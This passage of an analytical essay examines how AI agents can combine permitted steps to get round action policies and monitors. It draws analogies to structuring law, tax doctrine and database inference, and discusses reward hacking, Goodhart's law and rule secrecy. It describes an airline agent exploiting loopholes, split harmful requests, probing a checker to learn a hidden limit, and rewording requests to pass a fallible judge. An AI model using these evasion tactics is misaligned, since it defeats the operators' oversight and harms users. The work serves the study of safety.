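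In 1987 the Treasury also told banks to add transactions together. The current rule, eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. The total covers all of the bank's domestic branches but not other banks.

The law therefore contains three different tests, which give different results for the same deposits:

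| Cash deposits by one person | Test of each transaction | Daily total at each bank | Offence of structuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 at once | Report | Report | None, since nothing was split |
| $5,000 and $6,000 at one bank on the same day | No report | Report, for $11,000 | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |
| $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Thursday | No report | No report | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |
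| $9,500 at each of eight banks on the same day | No report | No report, though the deposits come to $76,000 | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |

The tests also need different information. To test a single transaction, the bank needs only the amount. To test a daily total, it needs a record of the day's other transactions and has to recognise that they concern the same person. The offence applies however many days or banks are involved, but prosecutors have to find out why the person split the money.

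Simply adding up deposits over a longer period would catch more splitting. With a weekly total, the deposits on Monday and Thursday would come to $19,000 and trigger a report. But a café that banks $2,100 in takings every weekday would also trigger one, because its deposits come to $10,500 a week.

### *Ratzlaf* and the question of purpose

The last row of the table resembles the facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino offered to accept a cashier's check, which a bank issues against its own funds, and lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. He bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks and used them to pay off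 $76,000 of the debt. At some banks, Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy one check each, but cancelled the purchase when the staff said it would require a report.

Adding up transactions therefore worked inside each bank, but no bank could count what the Ratzlafs had bought elsewhere.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports. But the statute punished only people who violated it "willfully", and he argued that this required the government to prove he knew splitting was illegal. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shop owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit, and someone else might split deposits for fear that a report would attract burglars. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 Supreme Court decision about a two-cent stamp duty on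 cheques for $20 or more. The Court had said that a person could lawfully avoid the duty by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that anyone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report must already know that the law regulates such transactions, and so has fair warning.

Congress sided with the dissenters within nine months. The U.S. Department of Justice says many prosecutions collapsed after the ruling because agents had not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Since 23 September 1994, the government has had to prove only that a defendant's purpose was to evade the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

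A checker cannot test for this offence directly. Suppose two shops each deposit $9,500 on the same two days every week. One does so because its insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, and the other does so to avoid triggering reports. Their traces are identical, but only the second owner has committed a crime. Anyone who judges by the deposits alone must accuse both owners or neither.

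American investigators judged largely by the deposits for several years. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, later audited a random sample of investigations from 2012 to 2014 in which the government had used civil proceedings to seize money for suspected structuring. In 278 of them, the auditors could tell whether the money was linked to other illegal activity. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reports that they found no such link in 252 of these, or 91 per cent. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

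Investigators generally interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanations.

The 91 per cent figure does not measure how often investigators wrongly suspected structuring, because splitting lawfully earned money to avoid a report is still an offence, and the auditors thought many of the patterns compelling. But the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of the people it caught were the wrong ones for that purpose. The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014, and it now does not pursue cases involving lawfully earned money except in exceptional circumstances.

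### When several steps count as one

Tax courts use a more general method, the step transaction doctrine, which also covers combinations of different acts. It treats a series of steps as a single transaction and applies the ordinary rules to that transaction. The doctrine grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering*. It differs from the economic substance doctrine, which disregards a transaction that achieves nothing except a tax saving. The Tax Court, quoted in The Tax Adviser, described a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the tax advantages. It said courts "are not bound by the twisted path taken by the taxpayer".

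For an action policy, the equivalent would be to replace a series of actions with the single request that would have had the same result, and then check that request. Someone has to decide when to do this, and courts have used three tests. They can be tried on the airline case:

| Test | The steps count as one if | Upgrading the cabin, then changing the flights |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The first step legally commits someone to the later ones | Separate, since the customer could have kept the better seat on the original flight |
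| Interdependence | The earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones | One if the customer then returns to basic economy, and otherwise debatable |
| End result | The steps were parts of a plan, from the start, to reach the final result | One, since the agent planned both before it began |

The binding-commitment test is the easiest to formalise but also easy to avoid, since people can usually carry out a plan without signing a contract to do so. Courts seldom apply it, according to The Tax Adviser.

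The U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* shows how the interdependence test can protect a taxpayer. Landowners had given a conservation group options to buy three parcels below market value, and they claimed charitable deductions for the difference. The IRS argued that the three transfers depended on one another. The court disagreed because each sale made sense by itself and the group could have exercised any of the options separately, depending on how much money Congress provided.

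In a Tenth Circuit case reproduced by Tax Notes, Super Market Developers claimed a loss of $2,353,258 on what it called a sale of a subsidiary's assets. The courts treated the steps as a single transaction and found that the company had really liquidated the subsidiary. The tax code did not let it deduct a loss on that liquidation.

Like the structuring offence, the end-result test depends on intention. An AI agent may leave better evidence of its intention than a taxpayer does, because many models write out a plan before acting. But these plans can be incomplete or misleading. And if a rule penalised agents for what they wrote in their plans, training under it could teach a model to stop writing them without changing what it does.

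Courts can also review a series of steps after it is complete, whereas a checker has to decide before the last step is taken. When the agent requests the cabin upgrade, there may be no sign that a change of flights will follow. The checker can allow the upgrade and review the trace when the agent requests the flight change. This works as long as blocking the final step prevents the harm. In the airline case it does, but the customer is left with an upgrade they may not have wanted.

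### Inference and the Chinese Wall

Computer scientists found early on that permitted queries could be combined to expose personal details in databases meant to release only statistics. Suppose a database gives out salary totals only for groups of at least five people. A user asks for the total for a department of ten, then for the nine people other than its manager. The database allows both requests because both groups are large enough, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the manager's salary.

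The database could keep a record of past questions and refuse any whose answer would complete such a calculation. But Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) that a refusal can itself reveal the secret. Suppose three employees, A, B and C, all receive different bonuses, and the database has said that the largest is £9,000. A user then asks for the larger of A's and B's bonuses. If it is £9,000, the answer does not reveal which of them received it, so the database answers. If it is less, C must have received the £9,000, so the database refuses. A user who knows how the database works will therefore learn C's bonus from the refusal.

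Their proposed remedy is to base refusals only on what the user already knows. The database would then refuse the second question whatever the true answer, so it would often withhold a harmless answer. The same could happen with a checker whose refusals depend on confidential files the agent has not read.

Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised a rule about combinations that financial firms already followed. A consultant who has seen one oil company's confidential plans should not advise its competitor. Their model groups each company's files together and then groups competing companies into conflict classes. A consultant may read a file if, for every file they have already read,

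> the two files belong to the same company, or the two companies are in different conflict classes.

A new consultant may start with any file, including one from either oil company. Once they have read a file from Oil A, they can read more files from Oil A or from a bank, but nothing from Oil B. What they may read depends on what they have read before.

The reading rule alone does not stop two people from producing the same result together. Suppose one consultant works for Oil A and the bank, and another works for Oil B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them there without either consultant breaking the rule. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that lets a consultant write to a company's files only if the consultant cannot read confidential material about any other company. This is very restrictive, because a consultant with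 access to both Oil A and the bank can't write to either company's files. Tether's labels, which follow data from file to file, are a more flexible defence against the same kind of leak.

The policy also works only for conflicts that somebody has listed. Competing oil companies are easy to list, but it would be much harder to list every pair of harmless facts that might together reveal a patient's diagnosis.

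### Secure parts, insecure whole

It would be convenient if a system were secure whenever each of its parts was. The two proofs about WPA2, which covered the handshake and the encryption separately, are a practical example of how this can fail. A simpler one needs only a secret bit s and a coin toss r, where each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One program publishes s ⊕ r and another publishes r, where ⊕ again stands for exclusive-or. Either output alone is a random bit that says nothing about the secret. Anyone who has both can combine them:

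> (s ⊕ r) ⊕ r = s.

In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough proved, more generally, that two systems can each prevent secrets from influencing what outsiders see, in a standard technical sense, and still leak secrets when connected. Researchers have since found stronger properties that remain true when systems are connected, but proving that each part has them is usually harder.

Information theory shows what a limit on combined leaks has to measure. Write I(S; R) for the average amount, in bits, that a response R reveals about a secret S. In the coin-toss example, each output alone reveals 0 bits and the pair reveals 1 bit, so adding up the separate leaks gives the wrong total. The correct sum for n responses is

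> I(S; R₁, …, Rₙ) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁) + … + I(S; Rₙ | R₁, …, Rₙ₋₁),

where each term measures what a response reveals to someone who already has the earlier ones. A checker that considers each response separately is measuring the wrong quantity, however strict its limit. With the right quantity, n responses that reveal at most ε bits each reveal at most nε bits altogether. To keep the total below 1 bit over a thousand responses, the checker could therefore allow an average of only a thousandth of a bit each.

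### Monitors that judge whole sequences

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. Safety tests had mostly checked whether a model could be made to produce a forbidden answer. They proposed measuring inferential harm, which is how much a model's answers help someone work out information the model is supposed to withhold, even if no single answer contains it. They proved that any defence that limits this harm also makes the model less useful. This is because facts that help someone infer a forbidden answer usually also help people with legitimate questions, so limiting those facts affects both groups.

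The theorem does not establish how large the loss has to be. The loss may range from small to large as the overlap between a forbidden topic and ordinary work increases. That overlap is heavy in parts of chemistry and computer security.

People have already split harmful requests to AI systems into parts that looked innocent. One response is to have a second model review the sequence. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2025) tested small language models that judged each new request together with the earlier ones. The best had a success rate of 93 per cent and did better than a larger reasoning model in the same role. This suggests that models often miss split requests because they lack the context, rather than because they are unable to judge them. However, the researchers assembled the test cases themselves, and somebody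 who could study the monitor might find cases it handled worse.

*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on complete records of agents at work. Some of the agents had a harmful side task as well as their main one. The best monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.87, which means it would rate a randomly chosen harmful record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 87 per cent of the time. Current models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, both at monitoring and at hiding side tasks, so this score is not a reliable guide to how well current monitors would detect harmful side tasks by current agents.

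A monitor that reviews the sequence after every action also has more chances to raise a false alarm as the task gets longer. If each review of a harmless task has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, and the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. In practice the figure would be lower, because the reviews share most of their evidence.

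Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, examined the more basic question of whether a monitor has the information it needs. In the paper's example, an agent that handles computer failures must have approval and a recent backup point before it attempts a repair, and it may send reports only to suitable recipients. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, passes selected events to two separate monitors, one that checks the order of events and one that checks the reports. In the experiments, enforcing the chosen rules required both monitors.

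Let obs(τ) be what a monitor sees of a trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct verdict on that trace. An exact monitor is possible only if

> whenever obs(τ) = obs(τ′), b(τ) = b(τ′).

In other words, traces must require the same verdict if the monitor can't tell them apart. If the records leave out which task an approval was for, the monitor can't distinguish approval for this repair from approval for another. It can refuse whenever the records are ambiguous but, as Ferrando notes, it may then refuse safe requests. The case of the two shops with identical deposits fails the same condition, because the bank's records do not include the owners' reasons.

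### What memory and linking cost

To apply a limit to a whole trace, a checker must store the right information about earlier events. Ferrando distinguishes attempts from completed effects. If a monitor treats one blocked attempt as a permanent violation, it will refuse everything the agent does afterwards, including valid requests. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal would avoid this but could also erase approvals or earlier actions that still matter. Ferrando's solution is to judge each request against what has actually happened and record failed attempts separately for later investigation.

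A checker that keeps a correct total can still let an agent exceed a limit if two requests arrive at once. Suppose an agent has spent £450 of a £500 limit and requests two payments of £50 at the same moment. If the checker compares each payment with the £450 total before recording either, it will approve both, and the total will reach £550. Ferrando's proof that a monitor prevents harm therefore requires decisions and effects to happen strictly one after another. This is a reasonable condition for one agent, but it slows down a company whose many agents share a budget.

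Linking accounts requires more judgement. Ray's daily cap of £500 applies to each recipient, so ten recipients could receive £5,000 in a day. The user may have wanted that, unless the ten accounts belong to one person. Banks face the same difficulty with businesses that have a common owner. FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects currency transaction reports, tells banks in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent. A bank may conclude otherwise if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's bills, but FinCEN says there are no universal rules for deciding this. If the bank does link two companies, deposits of $6,000 by one and $5,000 by the other on the same day count as $11,000.

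A company could similarly treat several of its AI agents as one when they serve the same user or pass work to one another. It would be harder to link accounts that an attacker had opened under false names. Stricter identity checks would help, but every user would have to undergo them.

Banks' experience suggests how much information this can involve. Some banks told GAO that they record who makes every cash transaction, or every one of $500 or more, in case that person's total passes $10,000 later that day. Three large banks interpret the same rules differently and record nothing about the person below $10,000. Combined reports can also become too large to be useful. One bank had encountered reports naming more than 750 parties, and some investigators complained that such reports mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace.

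Banks filed about 167 million cash reports between the 2014 and 2023 fiscal years, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them through the main search system. GAO estimates that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent a year. An unopened report may still have deterred someone, and nearly all the agencies GAO surveyed considered the reports important to their work. Still, the figures suggest that most of the information collected is about people no investigator ever looks for.

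In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher reporting thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Both changes would reduce reports about ordinary customers, but they would also let some people move larger sums without a report, including anyone who first kept an account in good standing for several years.

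Even a bank with perfect records would not have known what Ratzlaf was buying at other banks. Investigators can still find suspicious cases by comparing the reports that banks send to a single government database. Companies that run AI agents have no general equivalent. If an agent reads a file at one company and another agent uses the information at a second, each company's checker has only part of the trace. The companies could combine their records, but those would contain emails, payments and customers' details, and whoever held them all would know a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong.

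## Why searching harder and knowing the rules expose more gaps

A gap in a policy may go unused for years. Whether an agent uses it depends partly on how many plans the agent considers and how much it knows about the rules.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a policy permits a huge number of plans, and one in every 100,000 of them is harmful. An agent that picks a permitted plan at random will almost never do harm. But if it examines n plans, each drawn at random and independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them is harmful is

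> 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

If one in 100,000 permitted plans is harmful, the chance that a random sample includes at least one harmful plan is about 1 per cent for 1,000 plans, 63 per cent for 100,000 and 99.995 per cent for a million. A company that tests its policy on 1,000 permitted plans will therefore probably find nothing wrong, while an agent that examines a million will almost certainly find a harmful one.

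Coming across a harmful plan is not the same as carrying it out. If the agent carries out whichever plan scores best on its objective, the outcome depends on how the harmful plans score:

| How harmful plans score on the objective | Chance that the best of 1,000 plans is harmful | Chance that the best of a million is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither better nor worse than harmless ones | 0.001% | 0.001% |
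| Better than every harmless one | 1% | 99.995% |
| Worse than every harmless one | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Searching harder therefore makes harm more likely only when harmful plans also score better. For example, deleting an airline's customer records doesn't help get a passenger to Wednesday's flight, so an agent searching for better itineraries is no more likely to do it after a million tries than after ten, even if the rules allow it.

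Plans that get around a rule often score well, because people usually prohibit only things that someone wants to do. The airline banned changes to its cheapest tickets because customers ask for those changes, so an agent trying to satisfy customers will tend to rate any way around the ban highly.

The formula also assumes that the agent guesses at random, but most agents search more efficiently. Suppose a plan consists of five decisions with ten options each, which makes 100,000 possible plans, and only one of them is harmful. Random guessing would take 100,000 tries on average to find it. But if the score goes up each time one of the five decisions matches the harmful plan, the agent can settle the decisions one at a time and needs at most 50 tries. Real tasks usually give less helpful feedback, but an agent that can reason may need very few tries. In its notes, the airline agent started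 from the customer's request and worked out which permitted steps would achieve it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes what can happen when designers forbid bad behaviour one case at a time. If an agent's best option is X and its designers add a penalty P that they think excludes everything like X, the agent may next choose X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. For example, an AI system whose goal is to make people happy might give them heroin. If the designers penalise heroin, the system may find another drug with much the same effect. Each patch seems to work until the system gains new options, and then the designers need another patch.

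*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three preconditions for the argument. First, the agent must choose by consequences, or search in some other way that favours X′ for the same reasons as X. Second, the setting must be too complicated for anyone to list all the options that resemble X. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is almost the centre, but nobody can check every drug in this way. Third, the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess is complicated, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers do not have to keep patching its definition of a good position.

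Yudkowsky was writing about penalties in an agent's objective, but his argument applies almost unchanged to a checker, because a rule that blocks X works like an unlimited penalty on X without changing the objective. In the airline case, X is changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, and X′ is changing the cabin first.

It is doubtful that present-day agents meet the precondition about how they choose. When Anthropic explained the purpose of the airline's rule, the model stopped using the loopholes, whereas an agent that took the highest-scoring permitted plan would have moved on to the next loophole. Yudkowsky doubted that labelled examples could teach an agent to avoid everything of "low value", because that phrase stands for an enormously complicated set of judgements. Language models have learned many of these judgements from human writing, so his objection is weaker for them than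 for an agent that starts from nothing. However, an agent that knows what people mean may still not act on it.

As a remedy, Yudkowsky suggests letting the AI system choose only among strategies that people have positively approved, instead of everything minus a list of prohibitions. For an action policy, this means blocking whatever the rules do not expressly allow. This shrinks the set of permitted traces, but approving actions individually can still leave gaps. The airline's rules expressly allowed both the cabin change and the later flight change. Someone would have had to approve or reject the two together, and there are far more combinations of actions than single actions.

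### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describe all four.

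The regressional form arises whenever the score correlates imperfectly with true value. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who are not very good. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution around zero with the same spread. A plan that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, because half of that score is, on average, error. This problem is mild because anyone who knows both spreads can discount the score, and a plan that scores 20 is still better on average than one that scores 10.

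The effect becomes serious if very large errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that it depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

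The extremal form occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those where the measure and the goal were correlated. It is harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply and with little warning. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. In the adversarial form, someone deliberately games the measure.

One of these mechanisms, the regressional form, mostly does not apply to rules. An agent gets no extra credit for staying well within a spending cap, so it has no incentive to favour plans that merely look very compliant. The problem returns if a fallible judge applies the rule. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2 per cent of harmful requests, and its errors on different wordings are independent. An agent that submits a hundred wordings of the same request has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through.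 Judges' errors are rarely independent, so the real figure would be lower, but trying many wordings still selects for the judge's mistakes.

The other three forms also apply here. Authors write rules with ordinary plans in mind, but a wide search also reaches very unusual ones. The airline case fits the causal form well. An ordinary economy ticket usually means the customer chose to pay for flexibility when booking, but changing the cabin class afterwards does not make that true. The adversarial form requires someone who knows or can guess the rule.

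### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which an agent that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective drives overall value arbitrarily low. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute can require reducing another.

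For example, suppose a clinic's agent divides 100 hours of staff time into x hours seeing patients and y hours cleaning. The true value of a week is ln x + ln y (ln is the natural logarithm), but the agent's objective counts only x.

| Hours with patients | Hours of cleaning | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.00 |

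The true value falls without limit as cleaning approaches zero, even though the agent's score barely rises over the last few steps. A moderate optimizer that stopped at 90 hours would have done modest damage.

The result depends on how the true value is calculated and on staff time being limited. The logarithm has no lower limit, so in this example doing no cleaning is infinitely bad. If the true value were √x + √y instead, the best week would be worth 14.1 and the worst week the agent could choose would be worth 10. With unlimited staff time, the agent could see every patient without taking an hour from cleaning.

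Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that outcomes can improve if the objective refers to the full state of the world or if the person updates the objective over time.

### Proxies that can never mislead

When an agent can choose among all strategies, including ones that make random choices, almost no incomplete objective is safe to push as far as possible. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true value. They proved that, in this setting, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every strategy exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every strategy the same expected score.

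Random choices matter because expected scores are averages. Consider three strategies that the proxy and the true value rank in the same order, and then a mixture of two of them:

| Strategy | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| C 45 per cent of the time, otherwise A | 0.9 | 1.35 |

If an agent can choose only A, B or C, any move that raises the proxy score also raises the true value. If it can also choose the mixture, moving there from B raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. More generally, unless the two functions weight every possible trade-off the same way, some change raises one and lowers the other.

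If the agent has only a finite list of strategies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem with a correction, which requires that the strategies differ from one another in more than one dimension. It also proves a similar impossibility for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, and that result holds even when the list of strategies is finite. It concerns models that an agent uses to rank its plans, whereas a safety proof needs a world model that includes everything that can happen.

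The definition of "unhackable" is very strict, since even the smallest loss of true value in any case disqualifies a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes counting an optimized strategy as reward hacking only if it produces less true value than some reference behaviour, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict and proves that its own method of correcting a proxy avoids hacking in this sense. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues therefore shows that almost any proxy can mislead in some case, but not how badly or whether an agent would reach such a case.

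### From objectives to rules

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems with people who draft contracts, because both have to turn their intentions into terms that someone can implement. Contracts often contain both targets and prohibitions. Similarly, an agent under a checker has an objective, which ranks plans, and rules, which remove some of them.

Rules can help a great deal when an objective is incomplete. If the clinic requires at least 20 hours of cleaning, its agent will spend 80 hours on patients, and the true value will be 7.38, not far below the best possible 7.82. But if staff time has a third use, training, that neither the objective nor the rules mention, the agent will still do the 20 hours of cleaning but cut training to almost nothing. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies when there are rules, but only to things that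 both the objective and the rules leave out.

Rule writers could prohibit the agent from changing anything the task does not explicitly mention. They could also revise the rules whenever a problem appears, but this works only if someone notices the problem before the damage is permanent.

The result on unhackable proxies also still partly applies when rules restrict the agent. If the rules leave the agent a short fixed list of strategies, a proxy that never misleads may exist. But ordinary action policies remove some strategies and leave countless others, including mixtures of strategies, so this exception does not usually apply.

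These theorems include nothing equivalent to the guarantee itself. If a policy provably prevents payments above £500, an agent will not find a permitted plan that makes a larger payment, even if it examines a trillion plans. More search can make harm more likely only where the proved property allows that harm.

### What the agent knows about the rules

An agent can search hard without knowing the rules, or know them perfectly and hardly search. Its knowledge affects both how it might find a gap and what its operator sees beforehand:

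| What the agent knows | How it might find a gap | What the operator sees beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rules | By accident, while pursuing its task | Perhaps a few scattered refusals |
| Which past actions the checker allowed or blocked | By inferring the rules from those answers | Often a run of refusals |
| The full text | By comparing plans with the text before acting | Possibly nothing |

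An agent can learn a rule quickly from refusals. Suppose a policy requires approval for payments above a limit, which could be any of 1,024 whole-pound amounts. Each well-chosen attempt halves the possibilities, whether it is allowed or refused, so ten attempts are enough to identify the limit. Rules that depend on many facts at once would take longer to learn. A checker that explains its refusals, as FORGE does, helps an honest agent correct its mistakes but also reveals more about the rules with each refusal.

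These attempts leave a record, and a company can suspend an agent that collects too many refusals, which limits the search. If an agent could test only 50 plans before someone stepped in, and one plan in 100,000 were both harmful and permitted by the rules, its chance of finding one by random tries would be about 0.05 per cent. An agent with the full text of the rules and a reasonable idea of the facts can work through a million plans privately and submit only the one it has chosen, so the company gets no warning from failed attempts.

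Many agents need the text of the rules anyway. The airline agent had the whole policy in its instructions because it had to explain to customers what they could and could not do. An agent that learns each rule only when an action is blocked will waste effort and may have to abandon tasks halfway.

### When the threshold is known

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses a game between a Jury and a Contestant to study people who know the rule that will decide their case. The Jury chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting contestants, and the Contestant may then spend resources to change the features the rule examines. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the contestants' original features.

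Suppose a company's checker lets a purchasing agent order from any supplier whose reliability score is at least 70, and 70 is the right cut-off. Acceptance is worth £200 to a supplier. Raising the score by one point without becoming more reliable costs £20, so a supplier who knows the threshold will pay to raise its score by up to ten points.

| Supplier's true score | Threshold 70, unknown to suppliers | Threshold 70, known | Threshold 80, known |
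|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 65 | Rejected | Accepted after paying £100 | Rejected |
| 75 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted after paying £100 |
| 85 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The company gets every decision right again by anticipating the gaming and raising the threshold to 80. But the honest supplier with a score of 75 must now spend £100 to raise its score without becoming any better. If that supplier does not know the rule or refuses to game its score, the company will wrongly reject it.

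The cost function here is separable, because it compares one number for the starting point with another for the end point. For a natural class of separable cost functions, Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms whose error comes arbitrarily close to the theoretical minimum. In general, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small adjustments can't improve.

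Raising the threshold also works only because gaming the score is expensive. If a point cost 20p, a supplier could afford a thousand of them, and no threshold on a 100-point scale would separate good suppliers from bad. An AI agent can often rearrange its plans with very little effort, so the author of an action policy should not rely on a higher threshold. It is safer to base rules on facts the agent cannot change, such as the class an airline customer first booked.

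### The case for secrecy

If a known threshold encourages gaming, a company might prefer to hide it. Bank regulators have argued about this for years. A stress test uses a regulator's models to estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result affects how much capital the bank must hold.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) analysed whether regulators should reveal their stress-test models to banks. In their setting, revealing a model leads banks to game the test, but keeping it secret may lead banks that fear failing to invest too little in assets that would benefit society. The regulator can solve that problem by making the test easier. Even so, some disclosure may be better, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. An agent under secret rules could similarly avoid useful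 actions that the checker would have allowed, especially if its training penalised it for proposing actions that the checker refused.

The U.S. Federal Reserve has steadily disclosed more about its stress-test models. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of them, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began to reveal more about certain equations and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. In October 2025, after banking groups sued, it published documentation of the equations, variables and assumptions for public comment, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

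Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, set out the objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). Barr expected banks to move into riskier assets wherever the published models understated the risk, and to adopt temporary hedges that would reduce losses in the test but be unrealistic in a real crisis. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and concentrate on the Fed's. If many of them then bought the same favoured assets, the whole system could become more fragile. Barr noted that the Fed acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase, but did not try to estimate by how much.

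The Fed adopted the reforms in September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. It will invite comments on its scenarios and models every year, and it will average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models, as Barr fears.

### The case for openness

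Cryptographers have mostly favoured openness since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. Barr made a similar point when arguing against openness, warning that once the Fed had published its models it could not "un-disclose them". Making safety depend on a secret that is so hard to replace is risky.

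Verified policies fit Kerckhoffs's principle well where their proofs apply, and the Tether researchers assumed an adversary who knew the whole policy. The principle helps less when the policy has a gap. A cipher's key still keeps out attackers who have studied the design, but an action policy usually has no equivalent, so studying the rules may be all an attacker needs to do.

Fairness is a separate reason to disclose the rules. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the stress tests had operated with limited transparency and without "any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A customer could make the same complaint if an agent's checker blocked their refund, because they couldn't effectively challenge the decision without knowing the rule behind it.

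Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec argues that confidentiality has kept anyone from independently verifying regulators' models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources. According to a statement from the House Financial Services Committee, if studying a model let banks improve their results without becoming safer, the fault would lie in the model, not in its publication.

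The rules have the same gaps whether or not anyone publishes them. But fixing a flawed rule takes time, and publication also helps people who want to exploit it. Publishing the rules is safer than keeping them secret when reviewers find gaps faster than exploiters do and the author can correct the rules quickly. Neither condition is guaranteed. Barr predicted that banks would object to the parts of the models that raised their capital requirements and stay silent about the parts that understated their risks. Users who benefit from a gap in an agent's rules have the same reason to keep quiet, unless the company pays people to report gaps.

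Public consultation can also slow corrections. In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' capital requirements at their existing levels until it could consider public comments. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), calling those levels outdated and saying the comment process was already causing the stress tests to stagnate.

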